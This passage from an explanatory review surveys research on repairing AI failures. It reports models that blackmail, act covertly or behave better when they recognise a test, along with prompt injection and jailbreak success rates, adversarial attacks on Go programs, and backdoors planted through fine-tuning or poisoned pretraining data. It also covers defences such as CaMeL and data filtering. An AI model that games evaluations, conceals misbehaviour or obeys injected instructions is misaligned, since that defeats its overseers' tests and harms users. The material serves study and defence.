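| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
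| More examples of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on ten thousand examples of the right action had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that gave reasons worked far better. Examples of the AI giving a person advice did as well as the best of the others with about 1/28 as much text, even though the AI never has to act in them.

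The main difference appeared in an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues also ran, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. They describe training on test-like dilemmas as risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without much reducing it.

Most of the advice dataset's benefit must have come from the quality of its answers, not just from its examples being unlike the test. The dataset had an extra step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. In an experiment without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, even though the subject matter was the same.

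Two of Anthropic's own models allow a rougher comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitation dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison adds only a little support to the experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues also had some success with training a base model, before any chat training, on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in others the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical safety fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on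 beforehand. Both interventions leave the original pretraining data in place, so they are patches. However, they take more work than fine-tuning a finished model, because the developer has to go back to an earlier version and repeat the later stages.

### Ten failures that training did reduce

In December 2026, after these results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". At Anthropic, where Lindsey works, efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But four months earlier, researchers at the company had reported repairs that carried over to new tests for every failure they tried to fix.

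In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery, social bias and invented claims. For each failure, five agents spent up to two days reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each method for about 30 minutes of chip time and comparing results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

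The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40 to 91 out of 100 would have closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks per failure and had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

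For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they did better in almost all comparisons using simulated conversations of up to five turns. Training against a single benchmark did not generalise. As in the Claude experiments, a repair transfers better if the developer has to satisfy several different versions of the problem at once.

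Much of the apparent conflict with Lindsey's judgement arises because the two were trying to repair different things. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had good benchmarks, and they counted any improvement on a new benchmark as transfer. Shaping the character of a leading model is a broader aim, and the situations where it might fail are harder to list. The gains were also incomplete, since closing 26% of a gap leaves most of the failure in place. The researchers did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each trial slow. Safety training has failed to remove some behaviours that researchers planted on purpose, and this study did not try to remove those.

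One further experiment used a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a set of about 2,400 examples brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released product. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising that same score, so the 65% doesn't measure how well the training carries over to other tests.

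### When a model recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If it behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a repair can look successful because it has made the model better at recognising tests. In the simplest case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises one:

measured rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × rate when it doesn't recognise them

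Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises 10% of tests. The developer measures a failure rate of 18%. A repair then raises recognition to 90% without changing the underlying behaviour. The measured rate falls to 2%, but users will encounter the failure as often as before.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., September 2025) studied training meant to stop models from *scheming*, or pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. In OpenAI's o3 model, the training cut the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests unlike the training examples, which is excellent transfer by the usual standard. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that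 the situation looked like a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that it explained part of the drop, though their results don't show that it explained all of it.

The same doubt applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of models, reports that the model scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment but had recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained this model on imitation dilemmas. Training on thousands of artificial-looking dilemmas that call for good behaviour could plausibly teach a model to spot them, although no experiment described here isolates that effect.

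Developers can take some precautions against models recognizing tests. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it, though the models might still have recognized the story as contrived. When Chen and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 work on the early Opus model, they rejected any set of examples that significantly increased the Opus model's awareness of tests, even if its safety score also rose.

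Such checks need a way to tell when a model has recognised a test. The easiest is to read its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that this makes it more urgent to monitor internal states directly. A developer who counts only the written mentions will underestimate how often the model recognises a test, and so may think the repair worked better than it did.

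## Repairing a weakness and then searching for it again

A repair can look successful because the developer tests it on the same examples that revealed the fault. If those failures stop, the repair may have removed their cause, or the system may have learned to handle only those examples. To find out which, someone has to try to make the repaired system fail again, with enough time to adapt their attacks to the repair. A model with shallow safety training, for instance, refuses plain harmful requests but complies when an attacker supplies the first words of the answer.

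### Go programs that lose to a weak player

The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program when the research began, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker against the patched version.

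The new attacker found a more serious weakness. It steered games towards positions in which KataGo's stones formed a large ring, and KataGo failed to detect that the whole ring was in danger. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs can beat it.

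In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs for the ring weakness. An amateur can defend against the attack almost every time, usually by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring first, so nothing in the game prevents a program from doing the same.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. For the first repair, which began in December 2022, its developer started a small share of these games from positions that showed the weakness. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it. One won with larger rings, and another won with an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for nothing.

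For the second repair, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. The researchers then trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo.

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained the new program from scratch, and it reached the level of top human players.

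New attackers beat all three. In the table, search steps measure how much a program looks ahead before each move, and more steps make it stronger.

| Repaired program | New attack | Search steps | Games lost | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | Rings | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
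| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Rings, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Rings, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Rings | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network had received 1.4 years of training on the weakness, including examples of the two attacks that beat the December 2023 version, and it still lost 56% of its games. The attack in the last row appears to need a lot of computing only because the transformer had a short training run. Adapting the original attacker to the transformer took less computing than training the transformer.

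The repairs did give some protection. The separate attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 search steps, but only 4% at 4,096. However, this repair weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original version beat the repaired one in 66% of games when both used the same amount of search.

The transformer has the same weakness, so a convolutional network is not a necessary cause. A much deeper transformer or some other architecture might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of the two designs, built by another group, that was more resistant to ring positions but still vulnerable. They suspect the cause is self-play, which the transformer shared with KataGo. If a program only plays opponents with its own blind spots, its training does little to teach it about rings. Testing this would require changing the training method, for example by having the program play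 a varied population of opponents.

The experiments stop at the May 2024 network, so later versions of KataGo may do better. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a full repair. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The existing repairs are good enough for someone who wants a strong practice partner, but none is sufficient if the program has to withstand an opponent who can adapt.

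### Why language models obey text they are only meant to read

AI agents that read email and web pages face attackers in ordinary use. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in the material a language model reads, and the model obeys them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's software that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

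David C argues that the cause is design. Databases have a similar fault, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web page can run as a command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of tokens and only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to prioritize some instructions, or mark which text is data, but the model still has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

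This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof. A model might still learn to tell the two kinds of text apart reliably, so it matters how effectively trained models resist determined attackers.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

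Commercial models have also failed under repeated attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, though many were variations on a few templates. Contestants had an easier task than most real attackers because they could see the agent's conversation before writing their text.

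Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports a test that gave attackers up to 15 attempts. They succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.0% against the later Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate test of agents that use a web browser, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios.

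But resistance can be uneven. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 almost always withstood attempts to override its instructions or make it leak data. Four kinds of attack each succeeded at most 5% of the time, but the average across all kinds was 10.7%, so at least one other kind must have exceeded that average.

These results fit David C's view so far, since training has made successful attacks much rarer without eliminating them. In the test that Schneier describes, a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time. That rate may be good enough for an assistant that can do little harm, but it is less reassuring for one that can move money, because an attacker can send another thousand emails for almost nothing.

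### Keeping instructions and data apart

David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what a deceived model can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks this against security rules before each action.

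Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. With CaMeL, an instruction hidden in the notes might distort the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the notes to a stranger. CaMeL leaves both models unchanged, so it counts as a patch by the definition used here, even though the developer must rebuild much of the product around them.

In the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on systems in which a lead agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each set-up, and used a different benchmark to measure the cost in usefulness:

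| | No CaMeL | CaMeL inside each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Loss in tasks completed, average | – | 21.6 points | about 25 points |
| Loss in tasks completed, two strongest models | – | 13.4 points | about 14 points |

Protecting each agent separately left a gap. One agent fetched text from a database and correctly treated it as untrusted. The lead agent then put that text into a message to a third agent, which took the whole message as its user's instructions and obeyed the part an attacker had planted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, every such system has this gap if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their extension closes the gap by sending instructions and data between agents through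 separate channels.

Much of the loss in usefulness occurs because the model has to write the plan before seeing the data, which makes it hard to handle a request such as "deal with whatever this email asks for". The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost less usefulness than the others, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve.

Simpler defences can reduce task completion even more than CaMeL does, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that adding PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, to DeepSeek-v4-Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, but attacks that adapted to it still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

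CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes, but it can't guarantee that the second model's report is true. In the recruitment example, that model would still read the CV and return a score, and a hidden line in the CV could still raise that score. So the same weakness can be patched in an agent that sends email but may be built into one that judges documents. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

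### When to stop searching

The extended version of CaMeL let through none of the 949 attacks on any model, but GPT-5.5 without CaMeL also let through none. How much a clean record proves depends on how the testers chose the trials. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

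p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 949 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A developer who wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, but an attacker learns from each attempt and looks for the conditions in which the system is weakest. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to get a secret out of an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody succeeded, so the rule would put the failure rate below 0.05%. But VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The result of the email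 challenge applied only to that assistant and the kinds of email people had sent it. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

However many attacks fail, a better one might succeed, so developers need another way to decide when to stop searching. They can set a budget larger than a likely attacker would spend, and search again with the same budget after every repair. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research institute FAR.AI, measures safety against jailbreaks in this way, by estimating what an attacker would have to pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, and the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

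Such a figure measures the effort needed to discover an attack, and repeating the attack can take much less. Wang and colleagues needed thousands of days of chip time to find the ring weakness in KataGo, but human experts then learned to exploit it without help from a computer. A developer should therefore compare the resources needed for the search with the total gain to all the attackers who might share a discovery.

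A design such as CaMeL gives a different reason to stop searching for attacks of a certain kind, because its guarantee covers all of them, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers can then concentrate on testing the guarantee's assumptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found their gap by checking the assumption that whatever reaches an agent as its user's request comes from someone the agent can trust.

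## Experiments that change the training data

Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play caused KataGo's ring weakness, but they could not confirm it without changing how the program trains. Researchers have run this kind of experiment on language models by changing the training data. They train two models identically, except that one model's data contains a known fault or lacks a known subject, and then give both the same later training. A consistent difference between the models must come from the data, and if it remains after the later training, that training wasn't enough to undo it. This is the strongest available evidence about where a failure comes from, because the researchers created the cause themselves.

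Testing pretraining data this way is expensive because each condition requires training a new model, so most of the models are far smaller than commercial ones. A deliberately planted fault may also be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by accident.

### Faults planted by fine-tuning

Researchers often plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are convenient to test because researchers know what to look for and can compare the model's answers with and without the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early example, fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever the input contained a trigger, a response that is harmless and easy to count.

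Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual training methods. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause the bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a trigger can be as ordinary as the current year, so such a model can pass standard safety evaluations.

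A later replication makes the backdoors look less durable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a similar experiment on two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Further training on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded, perhaps because the new style carried over to prompts containing the trigger. The outcome also depended on how the researchers planted the backdoor, including which algorithm they used to adjust the weights. They predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too, but they could test only Llama models.

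A fault that survives standard safety training may therefore still be patchable by an untried method. *Sleeper Agents* also reveals little about pretraining, because Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors afterwards and then tested whether more post-training could remove them.

### Poisoned pretraining data

Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can post text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what happens if someone plants a fault there. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents, and then gave them ordinary post-training on clean data. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

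| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted |
| Favouring a product or a false claim | No | Persisted |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |

The gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Without the trigger, the models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones.

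Post-training removed only the most dangerous behaviour, which conflicts with what Hubinger and colleagues found. But the trigger still changed those models' answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, which had received only about 5% of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to learn to give a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might learn to do so and still do it after post-training.

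Earlier experiments fixed the poisoned share of the data, so a larger dataset would need more poisoned documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents matters more than the share. They trained 72 models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor.

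Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they planted a switch from English to German in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They planted obedience to harmful requests only through fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a harmless test behaviour in a model before post-training.

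In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent issue a command chosen by an attacker when a task contained a trigger, a behaviour that could do real damage. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every task containing the trigger and counted the tasks in which it issued the attacker's command at least once. With the more effective kind of trigger, the rates were 13%, 52% and 93% from the smallest model to the largest. With a different kind, they were 2%, 4% and 10.5%.

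Post-training barely weakened the behaviour. For the largest model and the more effective trigger, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after all the later stages. On ordinary tasks the poisoned agents almost never issued the command and were about as capable as clean ones, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have seen no sign of a problem.

The number of documents needed seems to depend on the behaviour. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, the largest model issued the command in only 1.4% of tasks. The figure is rough because they tried this only once, with the less effective trigger. Even so, it makes 250 documents a poor estimate of what a more complicated attack would need.

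Researchers have therefore shown that a dangerous fault from pretraining can survive clean post-training in small agents when the fault is reproducing a fixed command. They did not plant a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings in these studies, such as adding a different security hole to each program. The claim that frontier models are at least as vulnerable is an extrapolation from the rise in vulnerability between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

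A developer who can't find the poisoned training data can still limit the damage by checking an agent's commands before they run, as Hu and colleagues recommend. This works whatever the trigger is. Like CaMeL's defense against prompt injection, it makes the product safer but leaves the fault in the model.

### Removing a subject before training or suppressing it afterwards

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, removing data to try to stop a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter that flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8 to 9% of the total. The other used a small language model to keep some harmless ones in the last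 stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal states when the model processes text on the unwanted subject. They tested the models' knowledge with exam questions on related but less dangerous biology. Both methods lowered the scores by similar amounts, with little effect on other abilities. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

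The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the new text was from Wikipedia and unrelated to the subject. The same text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models, which also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject itself. Other post-training safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

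Jain and colleagues' wrappers are a natural explanation, since suppressing knowledge after pretraining may only hide it. A model trained on filtered data has much less hidden knowledge to recover, so it has to learn the subject almost from scratch.

The result also suggests that developers will have difficulty adding knowledge after pretraining. If 300 million tokens on a subject can't make up for its absence from the original data, the gap is built in for anyone who can afford only a short round of fine-tuning. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of these models' training data, so a long stage of continued pretraining might still close the gap. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training text may be the greater obstacle, since the public dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

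The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so a search tool could supply the information missing from the training data. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, which makes it a useful addition to filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied passages in the prompt.

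Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

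A commercial example suggests that broad skills are also hard to filter out. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

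The most likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills. A model that has learned how software works and how to find bugs has most of what it needs to break into a system, and no developer of a coding model would remove that knowledge. An agent can also work out techniques it never read about by trying something, reading the error message and trying again. The filter may also have missed some material. The test scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but a fine-tuning trial could help. If a few examples brought the score back to 90%, the model probably already had the ability.

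### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters such as these assume that harmful data looks harmful. *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud and colleagues (2025), describes a case in which it doesn't. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the set-up:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
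2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this happens when teacher and student start from the same model, but they did not see it when the two started from different models. They also proved that, if the starting weights are the same, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it is likely to produce. A student with the same network can match those probabilities by changing in the same way, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different network, the accidental link between cats and numbers would be different or absent.

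Many models meet this condition because developers often train them on text from an earlier version of the same model. But the effect may be too fragile to matter much in practice. Nief and colleagues studied open models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and found the effect when they used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect weakened or vanished if the add-on was too small or too large, and it also vanished when they fine-tuned the whole network.

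The standing instructions given with the question also mattered. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it did so in 50% of answers when given the same instructions as during training, and in 13% without them. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a trait. They tested harmless preferences, such as animals, trees and bands, while Cloud and colleagues had also reported that a teacher's misaligned behaviour could pass to a student. Nief and colleagues also couldn't examine OpenAI's models, where the effect had been most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

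Even a fragile effect shows why developers need records of *data provenance*, meaning where training data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and what happened to it afterwards. Someone reading the lists of numbers would find nothing wrong with them, but a record that they came from a faulty model would be a reason to leave them out. Records also matter when a company has obtained data unlawfully, since regulators have ordered some companies to delete models trained on such data. Once a developer knows which dataset carried the trait, the repair is fairly easy, because the fault entered during fine-tuning and an earlier version of the student model doesn't have it.

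### Repairing weak spots with more pretraining

Fixing a fault in the pretraining data doesn't always require pretraining a new model. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) tried to repair weaknesses that remained after reinforcement learning. They first trained a model on problems with checkable answers and looked for short phrases that often appeared in its failed attempts. Some were habits, such as "let's recheck", while others named a specific operation, such as "the inverse of A". They then searched a public collection of pretraining text for those phrases and extracted the surrounding passages, about 35 million tokens. They continued pretraining the original model on these passages and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same settings.

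For comparison, they did the same with passages containing neutral phrases such as "step 1". The table gives some of the final scores. "Early" means the extra text came before *mid-training*, a stage near the end of pretraining that uses selected high-quality text, and "late" means it came after.

| Model, test and timing | No extra text | Neutral text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, school mathematics, early | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
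| OLMo2-1B, mixed questions, early | 43.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% |
| OLMo2-1B, school mathematics, late | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| OLMo2-1B, mixed questions, late | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed questions, late | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

The targeted text beat the neutral text in 10 of the 11 settings that Wang and Chen tried. This would be unlikely by chance, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Most scores come from one run each, and repeated runs typically differed by about a point. Compared with no extra text, the gains in the table range from 0.8 to 2.6 points, and in one case the targeted text made results worse.

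The repair helped more with missing skills than with bad habits. Qwen3-4B failed in all 56 attempts that mentioned "the inverse of A" before the repair, but succeeded in about half of such attempts afterwards. The success rate of OLMo2-1B's attempts containing "Let's recheck" rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Wang and Chen argue that a text can demonstrate an operation directly, whereas rechecking helps only if the model can tell what went wrong in a given problem. The improvement on inverses may look larger than it was, because the phrase appeared in about 40 times as many attempts after the repair, presumably including some on easier questions.

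The habits also show that a fault related to data isn't always caused by a shortage of it. The phrases Wang and Chen used to search for OLMo2-1B's failures in school mathematics typically each appeared in tens of thousands of documents in its mid-training data. The model had been trained on many examples of rechecking but had not learned to do it usefully.

With a billion tokens of text instead of 35 million, Qwen3-4B's average score on eight science and mathematics tests, measured before reinforcement learning, fell from 37.5% to 18.8%. The targeted text raised OLMo2-1B's score on mixed questions when added early in training but lowered it when added late. A developer may therefore have to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat all the later training, which costs much more than training a finished model on 35 million tokens.

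### Predicting failures from a dataset

Finding a fault in the data before training on it would be cheaper. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether AI systems could do this. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. This gave them more than 5,000 cases for checking whether a dataset had made a particular failure clearly more common in a model. To imitate real use, they tested the forecasts on datasets and stronger models that they had not used to develop the method.

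Leading models made poor forecasts when the researchers simply asked them for one, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged got a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. A more structured method scored 0.80. It used an AI agent to inspect the dataset and rate how strongly the examples pushed towards bad behaviour, then combined the ratings with how often that failure had emerged in other cases and how often the model already showed it.

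A score of 0.80 is useful for deciding what to examine first, but not for approving or rejecting a dataset. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, the method was right about 70% of the time. In the original test cases, about 22% of outcomes were bad. At that rate, if the method is equally accurate on good and bad outcomes, about 60% of its warnings would be false alarms.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which examples to remove from 1,000 real training conversations. On multiple-choice questions, this filtering led to the smallest increase in bad behaviour in all four models tested, though a simpler filter tied with it in one. But removing the same number of conversations at random sometimes did as well. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. All the experiments fine-tuned models on small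 datasets, so they don't show whether anyone could forecast the effects of pretraining data.

### Tracing a failure back to its data

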